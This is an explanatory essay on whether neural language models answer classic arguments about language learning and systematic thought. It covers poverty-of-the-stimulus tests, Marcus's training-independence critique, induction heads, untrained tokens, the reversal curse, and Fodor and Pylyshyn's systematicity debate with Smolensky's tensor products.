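Chomsky's supporters say that children choose the main-clause rule even though they hear few sentences that would rule out the other one. They conclude that the input is too poor to explain what children learn, and call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

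In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on 9.6 million words from conversations with children. Neither reliably learned the main-clause rule. Bazin and colleagues also discuss PoSH-Bench, a collection of minimal pairs focused on constructions from this debate. A network with the GPT-2 design scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words. It did hardly better than chance on questions, and training on 50 million words did not improve that result.

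A third study, by Nur Lan and colleagues, tested networks on sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?" English speakers accept this, but not "Which article did you file the report without reading?" Networks trained on conversations with children could barely tell such pairs apart.

These failures are more relevant to Chomsky's argument than the good scores on BLiMP. But they come from fairly plain networks, not from GPT-BERT, which beat the GPT-2 design by 11 points on BLiMP when trained on the same number of words. Researchers should test the best designs on the hard cases before drawing conclusions about what can be learned from a child's input.

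Bazin and colleagues go further and argue that the networks work differently from children, partly because the type of text makes so little difference. Networks trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. This is weak evidence because, as Bazin and colleagues acknowledge, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them and still learn their language.

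### Giving a network a head start

A network that starts from random weights may need so much data because it lacks suitable inductive biases. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network such biases.

They began with a Bayesian model, which gives each possible language a probability before it sees any examples, called the prior. It then updates this by Bayes' rule:

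P(language | examples) ∝ P(examples | language) × P(language)

Suppose the examples are AB, AABB and AAABBB, and no string has more than three of either letter. One possible language has equal numbers of As and Bs, which allows three strings. Another has one to three As followed by one to three Bs, which allows nine. If all the strings in a language are equally likely, the examples have a probability of (1/3)³, or 1/27, in the first language and (1/9)³, or 1/729, in the second. The examples are 27 times as likely in the first language, which makes it the more probable one unless the prior strongly favors the second. Such a model can therefore learn a pattern from very few examples, but the calculations become too slow for large amounts of real language.

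McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of artificial languages from a Bayesian model's prior and had a network learn each one from a small sample. They adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn further languages more easily. The network then learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model needed. This took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model could take days.

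The network could also train on millions of words of English. It handled recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, better than an ordinary network did, and it showed more priming, the tendency to reuse what has just occurred. Its advantage on English in general was small.

The starting weights in this experiment correspond to what a child brings to language learning. They contained no English, but they reflected a prior that researchers had built from the operations of formal grammars. The result supports the idea that a learner with little data needs the right biases. It also shows that a neural network can have such biases without grammar rules built into its architecture, so a connectionist need not believe that the mind starts out blank.

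### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that networks without a built-in grammar have learned what Chomsky thought impossible to learn without innate constraints. He added that they learn grammar and meaning together, whereas Chomsky treats syntax as a separate system, and that they succeed by using probabilities, which Chomsky considered useless for explaining grammar. Piantadosi conceded that the models are trained on thousands of times more words than children hear, but cited evidence that 10 to 100 million words are enough for them to learn most syntax.

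Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied the same year in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. They argued that learning from little data is the mystery Chomsky had drawn attention to, and that language models show little promise of solving it. They also wrote that a scientific theory has to offer an explanation people can understand, whereas a trained network mainly offers predictions.

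Kodner and colleagues also pointed out that judging whether a model matches human ability requires a theory of what that ability is. BLiMP illustrates this, because many of its categories come from the kind of linguistics that Piantadosi considered refuted. However, researchers can use a linguist's description of which sentences people accept without adopting the linguist's account of how children learn language.

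Success with vast data is relevant to only some claims about innateness. Some nativists hold that a learner with no innate knowledge specific to language cannot learn grammar from examples alone, however many it gets. Large language models are good evidence against that. Nothing in a transformer's design refers to nouns or clauses, and pretraining provides text without telling the network which sentences are ungrammatical. Elman suggested in 1991 that a learner might manage without such corrections because a failed prediction is indirect evidence that a guess about the language was wrong.

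The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about the particular sentences that children hear. A network trained on trillions of words has had many examples of the crucial sentences, so its success is not evidence about a learner who has rarely heard them. The BabyLM results are relevant but so far mixed. Networks come close to people on common constructions and do badly on several of the disputed ones. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute the argument nor prove that children need an innate grammar. That seems right, because a small network may fail for many reasons, including poor training methods and a lack of general abilities unrelated to grammar.

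Even if a network learned all of English syntax from 50 million words, that would remove only one reason for believing in innate grammar. Nativists would then need evidence from children. For example, researchers could give networks different starting biases and the same input, about as much as a child hears, and check which networks make the same mistakes as children and no others.

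## Copying a word never seen before

Someone who has just learned the word "gerenuk", the name of an antelope, can use it at once in any sentence pattern they know. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the usual connectionist models could not extend a pattern to an item as new as this. He derived this from the equations of backpropagation, so he could predict exactly where a network should fail.

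### Four digits

In Marcus's simplest example, from *Relations between Variables*, a network must learn to return whatever four digits it receives. It trains on 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and is then tested on 1111. People answer 1111, but Marcus's networks generally answered 1110.

The 1998 experiments used strings of ten binary digits. A network with ten hidden units easily learned to copy all 1,024 possible strings when it trained on all of them. When it trained only on the 512 strings that end in 0, it turned a final 1 into a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

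Marcus described the failure in terms of the training space, the region of possible inputs covered by the values seen in training. In the four-digit example, 0110 is new but lies inside this space, because each of its digits has already occurred in that position. The string 1111 lies outside it, because no training example had 1 as its last digit.

### Why the last digit fails

In backpropagation, as in the delta rule, a weight changes by the product of the learning rate, an error term and the activation of the sending unit. This has two consequences for the last digit.

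The last input unit is 0 in every training example. The update to each weight leading out of it is the learning rate times the error times the input, so these weights never change during training.

The error at the last output unit depends on that unit's own target and activation. Its target is always 0, so training adjusts its weights until it stays off. The other three output units learn to copy, but this does not affect the weights into the last one.

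A network without a hidden layer shows the result. Suppose each output is a weighted sum of the inputs and all weights start at 0.

| Output unit | Weights from the four inputs after training | Output for 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first and third digits match in all four examples, so the network relies equally on both. Adding a hidden layer would not fix the fourth unit. The output units would share the hidden units, but each would still have to learn its own weights from them, and the fourth would still learn to stay off. Marcus called this "training independence."

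The answer 1110 fits as well as 1111, since the last digit was never 1 in the examples. Marcus objected that people generalize differently, so the network has the wrong inductive bias to be a model of them.

Marcus also tested whether more experience with the last digit would help. He first trained the ten-digit network to copy every string, so that every unit had been both on and off. He then taught it to reverse strings, using only strings that ended in 0. The network still could not reverse strings that ended in 1. People manage this kind of transfer easily. After seeing that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, they know that S O C becomes C O S, although S, O and C are new to the task.

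### New words and syllables

Elman's network for predicting the next word has a separate unit for each word, so the unit for a new word was always 0 during training. Marcus trained such a network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it predicted nothing strongly. It did no better when it had also trained on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket". Marcus's argument implies that a network that had learned the pattern with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

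The network could generalize in other ways. After it had learned that John and Bill both love Mary and Susan, Marcus gave it "John blickets". It activated "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70 each. He then trained it on "John blickets Susan", and its activation of "Mary" fell. Marcus objected that this sentence should not make "John blickets Mary" seem less grammatical to a person. But the network's task was to predict the next word, and "Mary" had become less likely.

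In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could extend a pattern to new syllables. For two minutes, some infants heard three-syllable sequences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", while others heard sequences with an ABB pattern. They then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from loudspeakers with flashing lights. The infants looked longer at the light when the sequence broke the pattern they had heard before.

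Infants might have noticed only whether a sequence contained an immediate repetition, so a further experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain one. The infants could also tell these apart. The researchers chose some new syllables that differed in sound features that had not varied in the familiar ones, so a network that coded syllables by such features would still have to generalize outside its training space. Elman's network failed the task with either kind of code.

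Looking times are indirect evidence of what infants compute, and noticing that two syllables match is simpler than applying an arbitrary rule. Other researchers proposed at least nine models of the result in less than a year. Marcus did not regard these models as a refutation, because he thought some contained operations over variables.

### What Marcus concluded

According to Marcus, one reviewer called the 1998 work a "terrorist attack on connectionism", but its conclusion covers only networks that use several units for each variable and learn by backpropagation or a similar rule. Under such a rule, each weight changes independently of the others.

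*Relations between Variables* states that networks can represent rules. If a network represents a number by the activation of a single unit, a connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, and a weight of 2 doubles it. The network can learn either weight from a few examples. A network with four input units can also copy any string if each input is connected only to its own output with a weight of 1. But backpropagation does not find these weights when the examples never use one of the units.

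Critics of early drafts of the 1998 paper suggested ways around the problem. One was to slide a window along the string and pass each digit through the same connection, which would copy 1111 correctly. Marcus agreed that this would work, but said it simply carried out a symbolic procedure of copying each digit in turn.

Another suggestion was to use distributed representations, so that a new word would consist of familiar features. Marcus replied that some new items would still have untrained features, and that overlapping codes make it hard to represent several possible answers at once. Suppose four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101. Activating the first and last together gives 1111, but so does activating the middle two.

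### How a transformer copies

A transformer fits part of Marcus's argument, because it represents each word by thousands of numbers and learns by backpropagation. But his derivation also requires each weight to learn independently, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, much as the sliding window does.

Splitting words into pieces removes much of the rest of the problem. A language model might split "blicket" into "bl" and "icket", both of which appeared many times in training as inputs and as correct outputs. The model also produces one piece at a time and has a separate output unit for each piece, which avoids confusion between overlapping codes.

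Shared weights make copying possible but do not guarantee it. A transformer also receives information about position, so one trained from scratch on the four strings could still learn that the last digit is always 0. To learn to copy, it needs training examples in which copying improves its predictions, and ordinary text contains many of them.

Language models often copy with induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the input is "a blicket is a".

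| Position | Word piece | What the first head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing |
| 2 | bl | "comes after a" |
| 3 | icket | "comes after bl" |
| 4 | is | "comes after icket" |
| 5 | a | "comes after is" |

1. In an earlier layer, the first head makes each position attend to the one before it and adds information about that piece to the position's vector.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 produces a query that matches any position that "comes after a".
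3. The key at position 2 matches, so position 2 gets most of the attention weight.
4. The value from position 2 carries the identity of "bl" to position 5, where it raises the score of "bl" as the next piece.

Once the model has written "bl", the same two heads look for a position that "comes after bl" and find "icket". Copying it completes the sentence that Elman's network could not complete. The heads match and copy whatever pieces are in the text, so the word can be new. Other parts of the model may make a different continuation more likely, as in "a rose is a flower".

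### Symbols that are new to the network

Copying a word is harder if one of its word pieces never appeared in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof, which supports Marcus, that ordinary fully connected networks fail on symbols absent from training, however much data they are trained on.

Transformers can succeed if the answer is a fixed label. Suppose a network learns to answer "same" for AA and BB and "different" for AB and BA, and is then tested on CC and CD. For a fully connected network, the test strings have nothing in common with the training strings, so it cannot tell which label fits. Attention compares the vectors at the two positions by multiplying them. If different symbols have vectors at right angles, the product is 1 for CC, as it was for AA, and 0 for CD, as it was for AB. The comparison works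 even if the vectors for C and D are untrained.

The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final weights are trained. It also requires many examples with a wide variety of symbols. In the experiments, even very simple tasks took a lot of data.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that a transformer can fail when it has to output the new symbol itself. They analyzed a single attention layer early in training and found that learning to copy some symbols didn't help it copy an unseen one if the vectors representing the symbols had enough dimensions. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so learning to copy A, B and C changes the layer's matrix mostly in the directions of those three vectors and hardly at all in the direction of D. This is a form of training independence within a transformer.

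Adding one trainable number, b, to each attention head solved the problem. The head then also passes on b times its input, whatever the input is, so increasing b to copy A also helps to copy D. This works for the same reason as Marcus's network with a single connection. With this change and a similar one to the way attention matches symbols, a small GPT-2 model also predicted Wikipedia text slightly better.

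Pretrained models may learn something similar without the extra number. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found patterns resembling their additions in some of GPT-2's attention heads. This is plausible because a model with far more tokens than numbers in each vector is trained to copy in almost every direction.

In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) further trained T5, a pretrained transformer, on strings from one vocabulary and tested it on strings from another. T5 generalized much better at copying or reversing strings than at classifying them, for example by whether they contained a repetition. This is the opposite of what the results on untrained symbols would suggest. T5 may have done better at copying and reversing because it had learned a great deal about producing text in pretraining.

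In a harder version, each correct answer had its own vocabulary during training, and the researchers swapped the vocabularies for the test. T5 did worse, probably because it could get the training examples right from the vocabulary alone. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also warn that success on a new vocabulary does not prove that a network has learned an abstract rule, since the new tokens may have similar vectors to the old ones.

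### Tokens that are never the right answer

The output layer of a language model has a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. The network multiplies this vector by its final hidden vector to get the token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A training step changes the output vector Wᵢ of token i by

change in Wᵢ = −η(pᵢ − tᵢ)h − ηλWᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, h is the final hidden vector and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to token i. The target tᵢ is 1 if i was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The last term is weight decay, a slight pull toward zero whose strength is λ.

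If token i is never correct, tᵢ is always 0, so the first term pushes Wᵢ away from h and lowers the token's score. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so tokens affect each other, unlike Marcus's output units. This does not help an unseen token, because the network improves its predictions by taking probability away from that token.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, showed that unseen tokens also become hard to tell apart. If tokens i and j never occur as targets, one step of training changes the distance between their vectors by at most a factor of

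1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where r is the maximum length of h and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token on any training example. Once the network has learned that neither token occurs, p is close to 0 and the distance shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a λ of 0.1, for example, it falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. The proof is for simple gradient descent, but the vectors also became very similar in experiments with a more common training method.

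The researchers trained transformers to solve logic problems such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" and to write out each step. The vocabulary included 100 tokens that never appeared in training. The models did well with familiar symbols, but when the query was an unseen token, a standard transformer left it out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one, and often wrongly concluded that the query was false.

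Lazić and colleagues then added attention heads that pass input vectors directly to the output. With 9,600 different symbols in training, the model could handle one unseen symbol. With 600 or 2,400 symbols, it learned this early but later lost the ability. When every symbol in a problem was unseen, the added heads were not enough, partly because the symbols' vectors had become so similar. Keeping all token vectors at their random starting values fixed this, as did resetting them every 100 steps, provided that the training symbols were varied enough or the model had the added heads. But fixed vectors made small models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so this is not practical for a general language model.

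Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found another way the ability can disappear. They put random vectors into sentences like "the gluck is wug" and tested whether the internal activity of BERT-type models distinguished the noun from the adjective. It did early in training, but by the end the test results were no better than chance. The vectors had not become similar, so the explanation must be different. As training continued, the models relied more on what they had stored about each word and less on its place in the sentence. Kim and Lee's models could choose "a" or "an" for invented vectors, but those vectors resembled the ones for real words.

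Models have much less trouble with a new word made of familiar pieces. In a small additional study, Lazić and colleagues built symbols from the 26 letters and tested models on new combinations. The models handled these well when the symbols were no longer than those in training. Performance got worse with one extra letter, and models trained on short symbols tended to cut off the end.

### Untrained tokens in large models

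Companies often build a model's vocabulary from one set of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens by examining models' vectors, then prompted the models to repeat each suspect token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

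Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Llama 3 70B had 462, while GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary came from its own training text, had 10. For one model with public training data, the measurements used to identify suspect tokens correlated closely with how often each token occurred in that data. This is good evidence that lack of training causes the failures.

Newer models still have trouble with some tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The table shows the repetition results for four of the models. The last column shows how many of the failing tokens the researchers could repair by giving the model the same text as a sequence of other tokens.

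| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed repetition | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 78% |

The repairs show that most of the failures come from the token itself and not from the text it stands for. One model took "fortawesome", a single token, for a fort-building game, but correctly described an icon library when the name was written as "fort awesome". However, Tang and colleagues did not test whether these tokens were rare in training. They also counted a single wrong answer as a failure, which is a looser criterion than Land and Bartolo's, so the higher percentages do not mean that the problem has grown.

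The Gemma 3 models, from Google, contain 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar these tokens' vectors were to one another, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. When they trained the smallest model on logic problems, it learned to use the unused tokens as symbols, but it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy, compared with fewer than 500 when the symbols were adjectives or letters.

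Marcus's objection thus applies to a small part of a language model's vocabulary. Developers can avoid most of the failures by choosing tokens that occur in the training data. The remaining failures matter more for a theory of the mind, because people can repeat a word they have never said before.

### Facts learned in one direction

Marcus also applied the argument to family relationships. Someone who hears that "the sibling of Cain is Abel" can infer that the sibling of Abel is Cain. In 1986 Hinton trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families, and it got three or all four of the remaining facts right, depending on its starting weights. But each person had a separate unit, so the network could not draw the sibling inference about somebody new.

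In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues found a similar failure in large language models, which they called the reversal curse. Models trained on "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". Marcus reports that the models answered none of the reversed questions correctly when the facts were made up, and did badly on facts about celebrities. For example, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often cannot name Pfeiffer's son. Marcus saw this as the failure he had predicted, and pointed out that the training data must contain a huge number of symmetrical relationships.

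One difference between the two cases is that the names in Berglund's experiments consist of familiar word pieces, so untrained units cannot be the cause. The cause is instead a lack of training in the reverse direction. Suppose a simple network has one weight from "Cruise" to "Pfeiffer" and another from "Pfeiffer" to "Cruise". When it learns to answer "Pfeiffer" to a question about Cruise, the "Pfeiffer" input is off, so the second weight does not change, as in the four-digit example.

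Recent explanations for transformers are similar. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a hypothesis that the tokens of B get no useful update because they are not yet in the input when the model learns to predict them. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer whose weight matrix stores forward facts in one block and would have to store reverse facts in another. Training only on forward facts leaves the second block at zero.

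Models may also not understand that "parent of" and "child of" are inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this in a controlled setting and found that the order of words in the training data caused the failures. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions. But if the data state the same fact both ways, the model no longer has to infer one version from the other.

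Another remedy is to change how the model learns to predict text. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, and they are less sensitive to the order in which a fact is stated. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against testing models by only swapping the two names. "Tom Cruise is the child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" does not imply that Pfeiffer is the child of Cruise, so a proper test must also replace "child" with "parent".

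Evans told Marcus that the reversal curse, in which a model fails to reverse a memorized fact, mostly disappears when the prompt includes the fact. This makes sense because both names are then available to attention, so the model can start from either one and find the other. Marcus still considers the curse a serious problem, since a reasoner should be able to use what it knows however someone asks the question.

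People also have trouble recalling things in an unpracticed order, such as the alphabet backwards. Marcus responds to such comparisons that nobody would want a calculator to be slow just because people are. That is a reasonable standard for software, but the 1998 argument was about whether networks generalize as people do. To use the reversal curse in that argument, researchers would have to teach people new facts in one direction and later test them in the other.

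## The argument that networks cannot explain systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could not explain why human thought is systematic unless it implemented a symbolic system, meaning that it carried out that system's operations on that system's representations. They accepted that a network could behave systematically and, unlike Marcus, did not predict particular failures.

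### Two ways to infer A from "A and B"

Connectionists and their critics agreed that the mind contains representations, which are states that stand for things, but disagreed about how representations relate to each other. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the disagreement with two small machines.

One machine is a network with a node for "A and B" and a node for "A". When the "A and B" node becomes active, it activates the "A" node. The other machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, the machine writes P.

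Both machines infer A from "A and B". On the tape, "A" is a part of "A and B". In the network, the two expressions are only labels for connected nodes, and the node labeled "A and B" has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label. The network would run the same way if someone relabeled the nodes "rain" and "Tuesday". The tape machine can also apply its rule to "C and D", or to any longer expression of the same form, while the network needs new nodes and a new connection for each case.

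### The premises

The argument has four steps.

1. Human abilities come in related clusters. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A symbolic system has such clusters by default, because it builds related thoughts from the same parts.
3. A network can have one ability in a cluster without the others, depending on its wiring.
4. So the fact that the mind is a network would not explain why it is systematic. If a network is systematic because it builds thoughts from reusable parts, it implements a symbolic system, and that system provides the explanation.

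To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can also say the other. Since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, they conclude that thought must be systematic too.

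Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same claim about reasoning. They argued that anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying he went with one other person, or with three, can also infer it from a sentence saying he went with two. They also bet that any animal able to learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They cited no experiments for this.

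An older argument for symbolic systems relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected it because people quickly lose track of nested clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nested clauses in the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred to base their argument on systematicity, which concerns short sentences that people understand.

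The third step relies on the fact that a network's connections are independent of what its nodes represent. Nothing about networks in general rules out a mind that can draw an inference from some premises but not from others of the same form. Fodor and Pylyshyn called minds with such arbitrary gaps "punctate". A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have a node for "Mary loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this was not enough, because a theory must also identify the mechanism that makes nature produce only systematic minds. The only such mechanism they knew of was a symbolic architecture.

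### Why a complete list explains nothing

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, to separate behavior from explanation. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "sees", then aRb means "Ann sees Bill". Suppose everyone who speaks this language knows all four sentences.

A network could store the four sentences as unrelated items, which is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. Its behavior would be perfectly systematic, but storing a list does not explain why the list is complete. It would still be a valid list without bRa. Of the 16 possible lists, counting the empty one, eight contain exactly one of aRb and bRa. If minds merely stored lists, it would be puzzling that nobody has one of those eight.

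A symbolic system can produce the same language from two rules:

- A sentence is a name, then R, then a name.
- A name is a or b.

A system that uses these rules to produce aRb can also produce bRa. If it learns a third name, c, it can produce nine sentences without any new rule. The list would need five new entries, and any of them could be missing.

So a good score on a test of new combinations does not by itself answer the argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas make this point against Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge with meta-learning.

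### What it means to implement a symbolic system

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the brain to the VAX, a common computer of the time. The VAX's circuits form a network in which electrical activity spreads between elements with thresholds, much as in a connectionist model, yet the computer runs programs that operate on symbols. A description of the circuits does not replace a description of the program, just as the study of molecules does not replace geology. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to a theory of how networks in the brain carry out symbolic processing, but they think such a theory would leave the existing psychology of symbols in place.

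Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same distinction against several arguments for connectionism. One of these arguments starts from the speed of neurons. They take tens of milliseconds to fire, and people can recognize a word in less than a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. Connectionists inferred that the mind cannot work like a conventional program. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this rules out only a brain that runs its programs the way an electronic computer does, since a symbolic system can carry out many operations at once.

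Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists a few other options. One was to claim that networks explain only some abilities, such as drawing statistical inferences. Another was to give representations parts but keep association as the only mental process. They thought this second option would not work, because association links things that occur together, whatever their structure, so no mental process would use the parts.

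### Representing structure across many units

Connectionists, including the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1987, complained that the argument was based on an unrepresentative kind of network. Its main example has one node for each thought, while most connectionists used distributed representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, added that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure, so it was wrong to assume that they did without it.

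Fodor and Pylyshyn had expected this reply. They wrote that a pattern over a hundred units can be just as unstructured as a single unit. A network might represent a cup with a pattern that includes a unit for "has a handle", but that unit describes the cup and is not part of a thought about the cup in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". They were right that spreading a representation over many units does not give it parts of this kind. However, Chalmers (1993) points out in *Connectionism and compositionality* that this shows only that a distributed representation can lack such parts, while their argument requires that it must lack them.

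Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a network with units for combinations of a person and a role, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object". The unit for "John as subject" has nothing in common with the unit for "John as object", so a network could have one without the other. Such a network also cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both activate the same units. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that anyone had a better proposal.

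*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way for a network to represent which word fills which role in a sentence. Each word and each role has its own vector. To link a word to a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a matrix called the tensor product. It then adds together the matrices for all the word-role pairs in the sentence.

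Suppose John is (1, 1, 0), Mary is (0, 1, 1), the agent role (the one who loves) is (1, 0) and the patient role (the one who is loved) is (0, 1). This example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role. Each matrix has three rows and two columns.

| | John as agent | Mary as patient | John loves Mary | Mary as agent | John as patient | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
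| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences have different matrices. If the network had added the vectors for John and Mary, both sentences would have had the same vector, (1, 2, 1).

To recover who loves whom, the network multiplies each row by a role vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For "John loves Mary", the agent vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), the vector for John, and the patient vector gives (0, 1, 1), the vector for Mary. For "Mary loves John", the agent vector gives (0, 1, 1), so the agent is Mary.

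With these simple role vectors, the left column stores the agent and the right column stores the patient, like two memory locations in a computer. Smolensky wanted to avoid such fixed slots, and the method also works when the roles are distributed. If the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6), the rows for "John loves Mary" are (0.6, 0.8), (1.4, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying this matrix by the agent vector still gives exactly John's vector, (1, 1, 0), although neither column now contains it.

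This solves both problems with the earlier scheme. John has the same vector in either role, so a network that can link any word to any role can represent both sentences. A whole matrix can also fill a role, such as "first clause", so the representation of a longer sentence can record who loves whom and who hates whom. But the representation grows quickly with nesting. With role vectors of length two, each further level doubles the number of units, from 6 to 12 to 24.

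### Whether a network can use hidden parts

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that in a symbolic system, the parts are present whenever the whole is, so they can affect what happens next. With distributed roles, John's vector does not appear in the matrix until the network extracts it. The matrix is the sum of the matrices for John and Mary, but it is also the sum of many other pairs, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such hidden parts could not affect mental processes.

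Chalmers describes an experiment that tested this. A network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units, and to restore them. With five possible words for each of three places, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned from 75 example pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. It then converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, without extracting any words in between. Converting passives into actives worked equally well.

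This is good evidence that a network can use implicit structure, but weaker evidence that it can generalize. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and the converting network had seen 60% of the possible pairs. Chalmers acknowledged that people need far fewer examples and did not offer the experiment as a model of learning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Hadley proposed a stricter standard in 1994. To be strongly systematic, a network should handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. The converting network almost certainly saw every word in every position, because its examples were chosen at random. Other researchers claimed to have met the standard, but Hadley thought their result was a borderline case at best.

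Fodor and McLaughlin raised a further objection that no experiment of this kind could answer. They argued that even a perfect result shows only that a network can be systematic, while human minds are systematic as a matter of natural law. Someone could just as easily wire a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent the last of the Mohicans.

Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind. A connectionist explanation would therefore need to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and explain how networks come to have that property under a wide range of conditions. He thought connectionists had done the first but not the second. This was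 a fair assessment. Tensor products show how a network can represent structure, but Smolensky designed them, and his design choice does not explain why every human mind can represent structure.

### Whether the objection proves too much

Chalmers also argued that the 1988 argument must be wrong because it leads to a false conclusion. It starts by showing that representations have no structure in networks with one unit for each concept, then extends this result to distributed networks. These two kinds include all networks, so the argument implies that even a network implementing a symbolic system lacks structured representations, which everyone agrees is false. Chalmers likens exempting such networks to arguing that life cannot arise on any planet, then exempting Earth because we know it has life.

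Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly make an exception for networks that implement classical symbol systems. They deny only that a network can have structured representations while its psychology remains connectionist. Chalmers knew this, but objected that nothing in their reasoning about networks justifies the exception.

Chalmers considered another reading of the argument that does justify its conclusion. On this reading, only representations that literally contain their parts can support systematic thought, and only symbolic systems have such representations, so any systematic network must implement a symbolic system. The whole argument then depends on the first claim, which Chalmers thought begged the question.

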